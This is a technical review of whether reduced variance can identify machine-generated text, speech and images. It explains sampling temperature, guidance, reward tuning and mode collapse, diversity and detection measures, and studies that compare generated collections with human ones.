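# Is Reduced Variance a Fingerprint of Machine-Generated Text, Speech and Images?

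## What "variance" means for text, speech and images

Many people believe that AI-generated text, speech and images are recognisable because they vary less than human work, with prose that is too predictable, voices that are too level and pictures that are too much alike. Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, argue that generative models are inherently prone to "regression toward the mean", with output that spreads less widely than real-world data. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, makes much the same argument about language, aesthetics and ideas together. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) compared a language model's internal numerical states as it processed human-written and machine-written text, and the states for machine-written text had lower entropy and lay along fewer directions.

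Whether reduced variance can serve as a single fingerprint of machine-made essays, voice recordings and pictures depends on what one measures. Ghafouri treats statistical variance, entropy and semantic diversity as dimensions of one thing, but concedes in a footnote that they are not formally equivalent. The word "variance" covers at least four quantities: how predictable an item is to a model, how much the item varies internally, how much repeated answers to one prompt differ, and how much output differs across prompts or models. Any of these can fall while another rises.

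### How generators work, and how developers train them

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Two settings change the draw. Temperature divides the scores before the conversion, so a value below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a value of 0 means always picking the top one. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

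Some text-to-speech systems work in almost the same way. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report*, treat audio tokens (codes for short stretches of sound) as another language, and their model predicts the next token. *TTSonic* (2026) splits the job between two networks. A language model predicts tokens that carry the meaning and the prosody (pitch, timing, loudness and phrasing), and a flow-matching decoder turns those tokens into sound in a particular voice.

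Flow matching is also a common way to make images. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training process that blends a real image x₀ with random noise ε in some proportion t, giving xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε. A network takes the blend as input and is trained to predict the difference ε − x₀, with squared error as the penalty. To make a new image, software starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the network's predictions in steps to t = 0. This process has no next-token probabilities, which makes it harder to apply text measures to images.

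Training runs in roughly the same order in all three media. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this order for an open family of language models. The base model is trained to predict data, first in pretraining on almost six trillion tokens and then in shorter stages on selected data and longer documents. Post-training comes next, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines its usual steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts and responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses in which one is preferred, without the separate reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both DPO and RLHF are forms of preference tuning. Automatic-reward tuning replaces human preference with a program that checks the answer.

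The speech model of Lin and colleagues went through pre-training, SFT and then RLHF. For images, *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes SFT on pictures required to be clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic, followed by preference tuning, and *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) also uses SFT and then RLHF. This order is a convention, and developers can skip steps: one branch of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to automatic-reward tuning. Most of the output people see comes from tuned models, and any stage could reduce its variety.

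### Predictability, and variation inside one item

Suppose a language model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125 to the four tokens of a text. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The four surprisals are therefore 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, with a mean of 1.75. Perplexity is 2 raised to the mean surprisal, here 2^1.75, or about 3.36, as if the model had faced 3.36 equally likely tokens at each step. The surprisals differ from their mean by −0.75, 0.25, −0.75 and 1.25, so their variance, the average of the squared differences, is about 0.69.

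A text in which every token has a surprisal of exactly 1.75 bits, or a probability of about 0.30, also has a perplexity of 3.36, but its variance is zero. A text with surprisals of 4, 5, 4 and 6 bits has the original variance of 0.69, but its perplexity is about 27. Perplexity and the variance of surprisal are therefore separate measurements, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other. Detection research has mostly relied on perplexity, which *Variation is the Key* (2026) explains as how "confused" a model is when it predicts the next token. The reasoning is that machine text should confuse a model less than human text does.

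Entropy is the average surprisal expected before the next token appears. If a model gives four candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3, which again comes to 1.75 bits. If one of the two least likely candidates then appears, its surprisal is 3 bits, 1.25 more than expected.

Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, use the gap between surprisal and entropy to detect generated images. Since the popular image generators supply no next-token distribution, they use a lossless image compressor whose networks, trained on real images, predict each pixel mainly from a lower-resolution copy. An image's surprisal is the number of bits needed to store it. A crowd takes more bits than a blue sky whether the image is real or generated, so they subtract the entropy, which is the expected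 number of bits under the compressor's predictions. They expect generated images to be *more* surprising than real ones, the reverse of the expectation for text, because the compressor models real images, whereas text detectors use a language model that resembles the generator.

Speech adds another reversal, since *Are These Even Words?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2025) computes perplexity over speech tokens and treats a low value as a sign that a recording is closer to real speech. Only some of the scoring models could separate fluent-sounding gibberish from real speech. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) warns against using a single perplexity for a whole recording, because that value mixes different aspects of speech.

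Within a single speech recording, researchers usually measure variation in F0 (fundamental frequency, heard as pitch), speaking rate, pauses and energy. *PhonemeDF* (2026) compares several such features, including intensity range and average syllable duration, in real and synthetic recordings. Within an image, researchers measure noise and texture across neighbouring pixels. Within a text, they measure the range of vocabulary, surprisal, or how much the file shrinks under gzip, a compression program that exploits repeated strings.

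These measures do not always agree. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), machine text had lower perplexity than human text under the older language model GPT-2 (30.2 against 40.0), consistent with the claim. But it compressed less well, to 0.587 of its original size against 0.541 for human text, contrary to the claim. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) found that machine-written Reddit comments were more compressible than human ones. The direction of the difference can therefore change between two text collections even when the type of measure is the same.

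### Diversity among several outputs

Diversity can only be measured across two or more outputs. To compare outputs by meaning, researchers usually convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network that gives similar items similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Subtracting it from 1 and averaging over all pairs gives the mean pairwise cosine distance.

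A similarity score means little without a baseline. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled many answers per prompt from each of a large set of models and took average similarities above 0.8 as evidence of repetition. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argued that 0.8 looks high only against the wrong baseline. Answers to unrelated prompts score about 0.11, but answers to the same prompt score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Neither study makes the most useful comparison, which would be with human answers to the same prompts.

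*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) measures diversity as an effective number of distinct items instead of an average. To compute it, one fills an n × n table with the similarity of every pair among n items, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides the table by n. The resulting table's eigenvalues λ, which describe how its content spreads over independent directions, add up to 1, and the score is exp(−Σ λ log λ). Identical items score 1 and items with nothing in common score n, so a set that scores 3 is as diverse as three completely different items.

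Average distance, unlike the Vendi Score, can't be read as an effective number of distinct items. If a collection falls into equal groups, with items identical within each group and wholly unlike between groups, the Vendi Score equals the number of groups. The average dissimilarity (counting each item's pairing with itself) is 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, so it changes little once a collection is fairly diverse. The Vendi Score ignores quality, however, so a collection of unrelated nonsense would score well. Friedman and Dieng advise pairing it with a quality measure. Image researchers also use the Fréchet Inception distance and recall, both of which compare a generated collection with a reference set.

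The result can depend on whether variance is measured in words or in meanings. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 outputs per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3. On story prompts, a tuned version used more varied wording than the base model but wrote stories that were more alike. Lexical diversity (the variety of word sequences) rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the mean embedding distance, which reflects differences in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

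Diversity across prompts or models is also a separate matter. A model might answer each prompt in one fixed way and still give very different answers to different prompts. Several models might each be repetitive without resembling one another, so Schaeffer and colleagues report diversity within each model, between the models' average positions, and over the whole pool. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) compares whole collections of texts. Human texts varied more in register, the style that suits a situation, than ChatGPT's did under either of two prompts, though the size of the gap depended on the prompt.

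The measures line up by medium roughly as follows.

| Quantity | Text | Speech | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability to a model | Perplexity | Perplexity over speech tokens | Storage cost per pixel under a model of real images |
| Within-item variation | Variance of surprisal, vocabulary, compressibility | Movement of F0, pauses, rate, energy | Pixel noise and texture |
| Diversity of repeated answers to one prompt | Pairwise embedding distance, Vendi Score | Spread of F0 and timing over repeated readings of a sentence | Pairwise embedding distance, Vendi Score |
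| Diversity across prompts or models | The same measures on a pooled collection, register variation | Spread of prosody across sentences and voices | Vendi Score of the pool, Fréchet Inception distance, recall |

### Why a model with little context looks narrow

Comparing a generated collection with a human one raises a further difficulty, because the people behind the human collection all had different things in mind when they wrote. The law of total variance makes the point exact. For an outcome Y and a context C,

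Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | C]) + E[Var(Y | C)].

The first term on the right is the variance between contexts, which measures how far apart their averages are. The second is the average variance within a context. Suppose prompts fall into two equal groups, and answers average 0 in one and 10 in the other, with a variance of 4 within each. Each group's average is 5 away from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is 5² = 25 and the total variance is 25 + 4 = 29.

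If the prompt leaves out the information that tells the groups apart, a model may respond as if there were one typical case, with a variance of perhaps 4. Its output then looks much narrower than a human collection with a variance of 29, although the model might reproduce both groups perfectly if given the missing detail. Xie and Xie use the same decomposition to explain why more detailed prompts brought ChatGPT's output closer to the real spread in their tests on incomes and paper abstracts.

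The equation does not predict a shortfall by itself. A model that picked one of the two groups at random, in the right proportions, and then answered accordingly would also produce a variance of 29 from the vague prompt. The shortfall arises only if the model settles on typical answers instead of sampling the full range. Xie and Xie attribute this to the finite capacity of models and the habit of sampling at low temperature. A collection with low variance can therefore come from a model that favors typical answers or from prompts that give little context, and separating the two requires giving the model about as much context as the human authors had.

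### What a general marker would need

Reduced variance would be a general marker of machine origin only if machine output varied less than human work across generators and media. Lower variance in essays from one company's model would not be enough if another company's essays, synthetic voices or generated pictures varied more than their human counterparts.

Machine output would also have to overlap little with human work, and two figures describe that overlap. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random generated item above a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items wrongly flagged at a given cutoff. For example, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reports gzip figures of 0.541 ± 0.03 for human text and 0.587 ± 0.04 for machine text. If those margins are standard deviations and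 both sets follow a bell curve, the AUROC is about 0.82. A cutoff strict enough to flag only 1% of human texts would catch only about 28% of the machine texts, and one loose enough to catch 80% of the machine texts would flag about a third of the human ones. On the Reddit comments, where the difference was reversed, the same rule would probably do worse than guessing.

The marker would also have to hold when the model, prompt or settings change. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) shows that sampling settings alone can push the lexical diversity of generated text above or below the human range, and that text kept within the range reads as fluent and coherent. Changing only the prompt can also have a large effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet with startling imagery, a measure of how many dimensions the pooled answers occupied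 rose from 43.7 to 120.2. A low value may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

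## Why theory predicts narrower output, and where it does not

Several common training and sampling procedures reduce the variety of a generative model's output, but each acts on particular quantities, and the basic training of a language model has no built-in tendency to reduce any of them. The mathematics therefore supports a weaker claim than that of Xie and Xie, who consider variance reduction an inevitable result of how generative models work.

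### Squared error and the average answer

Suppose a text-to-speech system has to predict the pitch of a syllable. In the training recordings, the speaker's pitch at that point is 20 Hz above a baseline half the time and 20 Hz below it the other half, and the text doesn't indicate which. Squared error is the square of the difference between the prediction and the recording. If the system predicts +20 Hz, the error is 0 half the time and 40² = 1,600 the other half, which averages 800. If it predicts 0, the error is always 20² = 400. Training to minimize squared error therefore favors a flat contour, although the speaker never produced one.

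In general, for an outcome Y and a prediction c,

E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)².

Only the second term depends on c, so the best prediction is the conditional mean, the average outcome for that input. *Using generative modelling to produce varied intonation for speech synthesis* (2019) calls the result "average prosody". Pitch varies less within a recording, and it doesn't vary at all between repeated readings, because the same sentence gets the same contour every time.

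That paper's remedy was a variational autoencoder, a model with an extra random input for differences in intonation that the text does not explain. In a test with 30 listeners, unusual values of this input gave more varied intonation than the standard system, with no significant loss of naturalness. Stretching the standard system's pitch movements threefold also added variety, but listeners found the result less natural.

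Flow-matching networks train on squared error too, but they don't have to produce average pictures. Such a network learns the average of ε − x₀ over all the images that could lie behind a given noisy blend. At t = 1 the blend is pure noise, so the ideal prediction is ε minus the average training image. Generating a picture in a single step would therefore produce that average, which is a blur. With many small steps, the random starting noise gradually determines which image emerges. If the network were exact and the steps small enough, the pictures would be as varied as the training images.

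### Maximum likelihood has no such bias

Pretraining a language model means minimising its average surprisal on human text. If people continue a given passage with probabilities p and the model assigns probabilities q, that average is

−Σ p log q = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

Here H(p) is the entropy of the human continuations, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how far q is from p and is zero only when the two match. A perfectly fitted base model would therefore have the same entropy as human text. If it started from the same contexts, plain sampling from it (temperature 1, no top-p) would produce text as varied as human text on all four quantities.

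The penalty for leaving out answers that people give is also large. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives a lower bound. If a share a of human answers falls in some region and the model gives that region probability b, the divergence is at least a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). Suppose 20% of people answer a question in some unusual way. If a model does so 1% of the time, the divergence is at least 0.62 bits per answer. At 0.1% it is at least 1.27 bits, and it grows without limit as b approaches zero.

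Real models learn from limited data, so they deviate from the ideal, and their output can be either too narrow or too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to one prompt coincide. They divided the model's collision probability by the target population's, so a ratio above 1 means the model's answers repeat too often.

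Random error in training pushes the ratio up. Suppose the true split between two answers is 50/50, and half of the training runs give 60/40 while the other half give 40/60. The runs are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. Systematic error can push the ratio down. If the true split is 90/10 and the model gives 80/20, the collision probability is 0.68 instead of 0.82, so the model is too diverse.

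Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed √KL(p‖q). With a divergence of 0.01 (in natural-log units), they differ by at most 0.1, so a model that fits the population well enough can't be much less diverse than the population. The researchers fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on real answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough data, all four came close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from above and below.

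### Temperature and top-p

Narrowing often comes in after training, when software draws the tokens, usually at a temperature below 1. Applying a temperature τ amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ).

If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the formula at a temperature of 0.5 squares them to 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Entropy falls from 1.49 to 1.23 bits. Top-p sampling can reduce entropy further. With p = 0.75 and no temperature change, it removes the third token, raises the other two to 0.625 and 0.375, and lowers entropy to 0.95 bits. Top-k sampling also removes the least likely tokens, but it keeps a fixed number.

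The loss of a quarter of a bit per choice adds up over a text. After a hundred such choices in a row, it reaches about 25 bits, which divides the effective number of different texts by more than 40 million. Repeated answers therefore become much less diverse. The text also becomes more predictable. Measured with the original probabilities, the average surprisal in the example falls from 1.49 to 1.31 bits, so perplexity falls from 2.80 to 2.49.

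Diversity across prompts need not fall, even at a temperature of 0. A temperature above 1 widens the distribution but also produces more unlikely and sometimes nonsensical tokens.

### Guidance in image generators

Image generators have their own version of low-temperature sampling. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in diffusion models, strengthens the influence of the prompt. At each step the network estimates a score, the direction in which a small change would make the image more probable, once with the prompt y and once without it. The software then combines the two, in the form that *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) gives, as

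(1 + η) s(x, y) − η s(x).

With η = 0 there is no guidance. A larger η pushes the image towards what is typical for the prompt and away from what is typical of images in general. Applying the formula to the distribution of finished images would give a distribution proportional to p(x | y)^(1+η) / p(x)^η.

Suppose some feature of an image, such as its brightness, follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 for any one prompt, and the prompts' averages follow a bell curve with a variance of 4. The whole pool then has a variance of 5. With η = 2, guidance reduces the variance within each prompt to 0.38. But it also moves each prompt's average away from the centre of the pool, which raises the variance between prompts from 4 to 5.33. The pool's total variance therefore rises from 5 to 5.71, even though repeated images for one prompt have become more alike.

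Real generators only roughly follow this calculation, because they apply the formula at every noise level, not only to the finished image. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) used small mixtures of bell curves to compare two standard samplers that in theory give different results under the same guidance, so one formula can't describe both. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) reviews analyses in which guidance lowers entropy, but most cover only one-dimensional or bell-curve cases. One distortion, a build-up of samples at the edge of the distribution, vanished in high dimensions. The loss of diversity for a single prompt is therefore a well-supported tendency, but its size in a real generator has to be measured.

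### Mode collapse in adversarial networks

Researchers first saw mode collapse in generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. One network makes images, and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Because the second network typically scores images one at a time, the first can do well by repeating a few convincing images. This reduces variation between images but not necessarily within them, since each may be as detailed as a photograph.

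### Reward maximisation

Reward tuning also scores outputs one at a time. Let π(y) be the probability that the tuned model gives answer y, let π_ref(y) be the probability under the reference model (usually the model before this stage of tuning), and let R(y) be the reward. Developers commonly maximise

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is KL(π‖π_ref), a penalty for moving away from the reference, and β sets its weight. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the maximum is where, for every answer,

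R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β − λ = 0,

with the same constant λ throughout. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Without the penalty, the best policy is to give only the answers with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, concluded that such plain reward maximisation leads unavoidably to collapse.

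Preference tuning learns its rewards from comparisons, usually by fitting them so that the share of raters who prefer answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))). If 60% of raters prefer A, then exp(R(A) − R(B)) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the reference gives both answers equal probability, the tuned model's odds of giving A are 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1 the odds are 1.5 and A appears 60% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5¹⁰, about 57.7, and A appears 98.3% of the time.

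Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state this as a proposition about two outcomes. If a share p of raters prefers y, the optimal policy is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β), for both RLHF and DPO. They report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to between the 10th and the 100th power. With an 80/20 split and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the minority answer about once in a million tries. Even in a trivial choice between two synonyms, if raters slightly prefer one, the optimal policy uses it almost every time.

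*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that the penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer the reference could give keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but some could be as low as one in a million, which a sample of a few dozen answers could not distinguish from zero.

The formula can also predict broader output. If the reference model produces A only 5% of the time and 60% of raters prefer it, tuning at β = 0.1 raises A's share to about 75%, and entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.81 bits. Whether output narrows or broadens depends on whether raters prefer what the reference model already produces most often. The formula also doesn't directly predict variation within an item. If listeners prefer lively voices, tuning could make every recording livelier while making the recordings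 more alike.

Some narrowing may be desirable. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in their preference data, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be noise. If a 60/40 split reflects careless clicking rather than a real difference in taste, favouring the majority filters out some of the noise, as a vote would.

### Is collapse built into the objective?

Textbooks often explain the difference between supervised and reward training by the direction of the divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as minimising the forward divergence, KL(p‖q), which pushes the model to cover all the modes (clusters of likely outputs), and reinforcement learning as minimising the reverse, KL(q‖p), which allows the model to concentrate on one. In the earlier example, a model that completely drops the answers of 20% of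 people has an infinite forward divergence but a reverse divergence of only log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, think this explanation misses the main problem. The difference matters when a model is too simple to match its target, as when one bell curve has to stand for two humps. A flexible model can come close to its target in either direction, so what counts is whether the target is itself diverse. For the optimum derived above, the ratio of any two answers is

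log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β.

If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 even perfect training makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as likely, so the model will effectively never produce the other one.

If both answers earn the same reward, as correct answers to a maths problem usually do, the last term vanishes and they keep their reference ratio whatever β is. An answer that was 15 times as common as the other before tuning stays 15 times as common. GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as a failure of diversity too, because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. The preserved ratio is a weaker explanation of *lost* variety, since the optimum is exactly as varied among the correct answers as the reference was. The ICLR 2026 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning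 is Designed to Mode Collapse* says that common settings "tend to" specify concentrated targets, which is easier to defend than the title.

The experiments showed more narrowing than this part of the theory predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a small language model for answering either 1 or 2. All but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, the more likely answer before training. Unless the original ratio between the two probabilities was already extreme, something in the training process must have pushed the model past the optimum.

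Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. During training the model learns from answers that it produces itself, so a common answer gets more updates than a rare one. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward, then under idealised training

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

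TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) had already suspected something similar in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, though tests of their fix gave mixed results. Sinha and colleagues go further and argue that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. They trained a program on a grid where two endpoints gave the same reward, but 35 routes led to one and only 7 to the other. After ordinary training, the program went to the first almost every time.

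Collapse isn't quite "inevitable" under their equation. If every answer earns the same reward, each aᵢ is zero and the probabilities don't change. If two correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the more common correct answer does pull ahead, but the effect fades as the wrong answers disappear. For example, if the correct answers start at 50% and 30% and a wrong one at 20%, solving the equation shows the ratio between the correct answers growing from 1.7 to about 3.8 by the time the wrong answer is down to 1%, and to about 9.5 at 0.1%. The output does drift towards sameness, but slowly. With a KL penalty, the optimum keeps equally rewarded answers at their reference ratio. Collapse is a strong tendency when the penalty is weak and training runs long.

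### Proposed changes to the objective

If the objective causes the narrowing, a different objective should prevent it. The KL penalty rewards both entropy and answers that are likely under the reference model. Slocum and colleagues weight these separately, with α for entropy and β for closeness to the reference, and call the method Soft Preference Learning. The two-outcome optimum becomes π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) p^(1/α). With a uniform reference and the 60/40 split, the optimal model answers A 98.3% of the time at α = β = 0.1, 88% at α = 0.2, and 60% at α = 1.

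The ratio α/β acts like a temperature on whole answers, which is not equivalent to a temperature on single tokens. Suppose a model opens a reply with "A" 60% of the time, followed by any of ten equally likely endings, and with "B" 40% of the time, followed by a single ending. At a temperature of 0.5, token-by-token scaling produces the B reply 31% of the time and whole-answer scaling produces it 82% of the time. Whole-answer scaling always keeps answers in the same order of probability, which helps to preserve quality when the temperature goes up. With 128 attempts at each problem, Soft Preference Learning solved 58% of hard grade-school maths problems and DPO solved 49%. On easy and medium problems, DPO did best.

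Setting α too high weakens the influence of the reference, which provides much of the text's fluency. At α = 10β, an answer a million times likelier than another under the reference keeps only a fourfold advantage. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell at high settings of α, though their model still didn't produce the strings of nonsense that high token temperatures did.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward, giving every answer above a quality threshold R(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)), where z is one good answer chosen as an anchor. Putting this into the formula for the optimum cancels π_ref(y), so all good answers end up equally likely. On the 1-or-2 task, many runs gave the two numbers in nearly equal proportions. On open-ended questions, the best version produced 4.62 distinct kinds of answer on average, against 3.96 for a common reward-tuning method and 4.01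 before tuning. However, diversity in embeddings fell from 0.220 before tuning to 0.193 after, with both the new reward and the common method.

Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often the answer appears in the current batch. In theory, answers then settle at frequencies proportional to their rewards. On three puzzle benchmarks with many valid solutions, the share of solutions found rose from 16% to 44%, from 32% to 90% and from 10% to 61%. The method has to count identical answers, which is easy for puzzles and hard for essays or pictures. Under proportional frequencies, the model also keeps producing mediocre answers, because an answer that earns half the top reward still appears half as often as the best.

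For images, *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the counting problem by grouping similar-looking pictures and giving a bonus to those in small groups. It also strengthens the penalty in the early steps of generation, since about 66% of the change in diversity happened in the first third of the steps. At matched quality, semantic diversity rose by 13% to 18%. Most directly, *MaD-RL* (2026) rewards a language model for matching a target distribution, which works where the target is known.

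*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) deliberately accepts less variety to try to improve performance, replacing the usual penalty with one that pushes the model more strongly toward a single mode.

### The argument from finite parameters

Xie and Xie argue on different grounds that narrower output is inevitable. They say human phenomena vary without limit while a model has a finite number of parameters, so it has to simplify and its output has to vary less than reality.

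Simplification loses information, but not necessarily variance. Take the two equal groups of answers from the earlier example, which averaged 0 and 10 with a variance of 4 in each, and fit a single bell curve to all of them. A bell curve has only two parameters and can't represent two groups, but maximum likelihood gives it a mean of 5 and a variance of 29, the same variance as the data. Its shape is wrong, because its output is most common near 5, where few real answers lie. Fitting the same curve by reverse divergence would put it over one group, with a variance of about 4, and squared error would yield the number 5 every time, with a variance of 0. The number of parameters is the same in all three cases, so the difference in variance comes from the objective.

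Skobelev and colleagues respond with experiments in which more data from the target population corrected low diversity, which it might not have done if low diversity were inherent. Xie and Xie's income test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they asked ChatGPT to *predict* each person's income. The best guess from only a person's age, race and gender is near the average, so narrow guesses don't show whether the model could have produced a realistic spread.

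One part of their argument is sounder. Random variation in a model's output is not the same as the differences between actual people, which reflect beliefs and circumstances that no prompt mentions. A model can match a population's variance without accurately representing any of its members, but that does not help a detector that relies on reduced variance.

### What users and developers can undo

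None of these mechanisms is inherent to generative modelling. A user with access to the settings can reset the temperature to 1 and turn off top-p or guidance, although quality may suffer. Avoiding averaged prosody requires a different model, one that samples. Reward tuning narrows output by changing the model's weights, so ordinary settings may not reverse it.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this on GPT-4o. Asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, the model answered A in all 200 calls. On some targets, the scores of the top two options differed by more than 14. With a gap of 14, a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17. The service allowed at most 2, which would produce the second option about once in 1,100 calls. Base models came closer to the requested proportions in all three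 families compared, but they also failed on some targets, so tuning is not the only source of error.

Tuning had not erased the model's information about the distribution, however. When Jang and colleagues asked the model to describe the distribution in one call instead of drawing from it, its answer was within 0.03 of the target on average, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). Repeated single answers were 0.52 away. On 100 questions from real opinion surveys, the description was 0.22 away from the public's answers, compared with 0.46 for simulated respondents. For researchers who need a separate answer from each simulated respondent, shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls reduced the error by 21%.

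## Comparing collections of human and generated text

Many researchers have compared how much collections of human and generated writing vary. The ideas in the generated collections usually vary less, but the words often vary more. The size of the gap depends on how much information the researchers put in the prompt.

### Incomes and abstracts at several levels of detail

Xie and Xie varied that information. In their first test, they asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 respondents to an American survey, the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979. The shortest prompt gave only age, race and gender. A longer one added occupation, and the longest added the person's income in five earlier years. With the shortest prompt, people of the same age, race and gender got nearly the same prediction, so the predictions were far less spread out than real incomes. The longer prompts widened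 the spread, though even the longest didn't fully match the spread of real incomes.

As explained earlier, a model that makes narrow predictions may still be able to produce a realistic spread, because even a perfect forecaster's predictions would vary only as much as the given facts explain. If age, race and gender explained 10% of the variance in incomes, the standard deviation of the best possible predictions would be √0.10, or about 32%, of the standard deviation of actual incomes. If adding past incomes raised the explained share to 64%, the figure would be 80%.

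The second test is closer to ordinary writing. Xie and Xie took 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers from the preprint server arXiv and had ChatGPT write new versions from the paper's subject, its title, a summary of the abstract, or the full abstract with a request to refine it. They then measured how similar in meaning the abstracts in each set were. The less ChatGPT was given, the more alike its abstracts were, and their diversity came close to that of the originals only when it was given the full abstract.

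The comparison is unfair at both ends of this scale. Many papers share a subject, so many of the subject-only prompts must have been nearly identical, while each human author described different research. When given the full abstract, ChatGPT only edited it, so the diversity came from the human authors. Prompting with the title is a better test because it points to one paper, and the generated abstracts were still more alike than the real ones. But a title doesn't reveal the results, which the human authors knew. The version accepted by the *Chinese Journal of Sociology*, *When artificial intelligence makes everything similar* (2026), still presents the narrowing as inherent to generative models. The two tests are consistent with that, but the results would look much the same if the model merely lacked information that the human authors had.

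### Essays and ideas on the same question

Researchers can also compare people's and models' answers to the same question. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,600 college admissions essays from 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT was publicly available, with 1,000 essays that GPT-5-mini wrote on the same prompts. The researchers converted each sentence into an embedding and looked for clusters of similar sentences. A sentence scored high if it lay far from the clusters or fell between several of them, and an essay's score was the average of its sentences' scores.

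The researchers then drew 120 human and 120 generated essays per group at random, 1,000 times. The human essays scored higher by a median of 0.99 standardised units. The gap was 1.30 on a task that asked for unusual uses of a brick or a knife, and 1.14 on a task that asked for advice for a student whose roommate was stealing food from the pizzeria where both worked.

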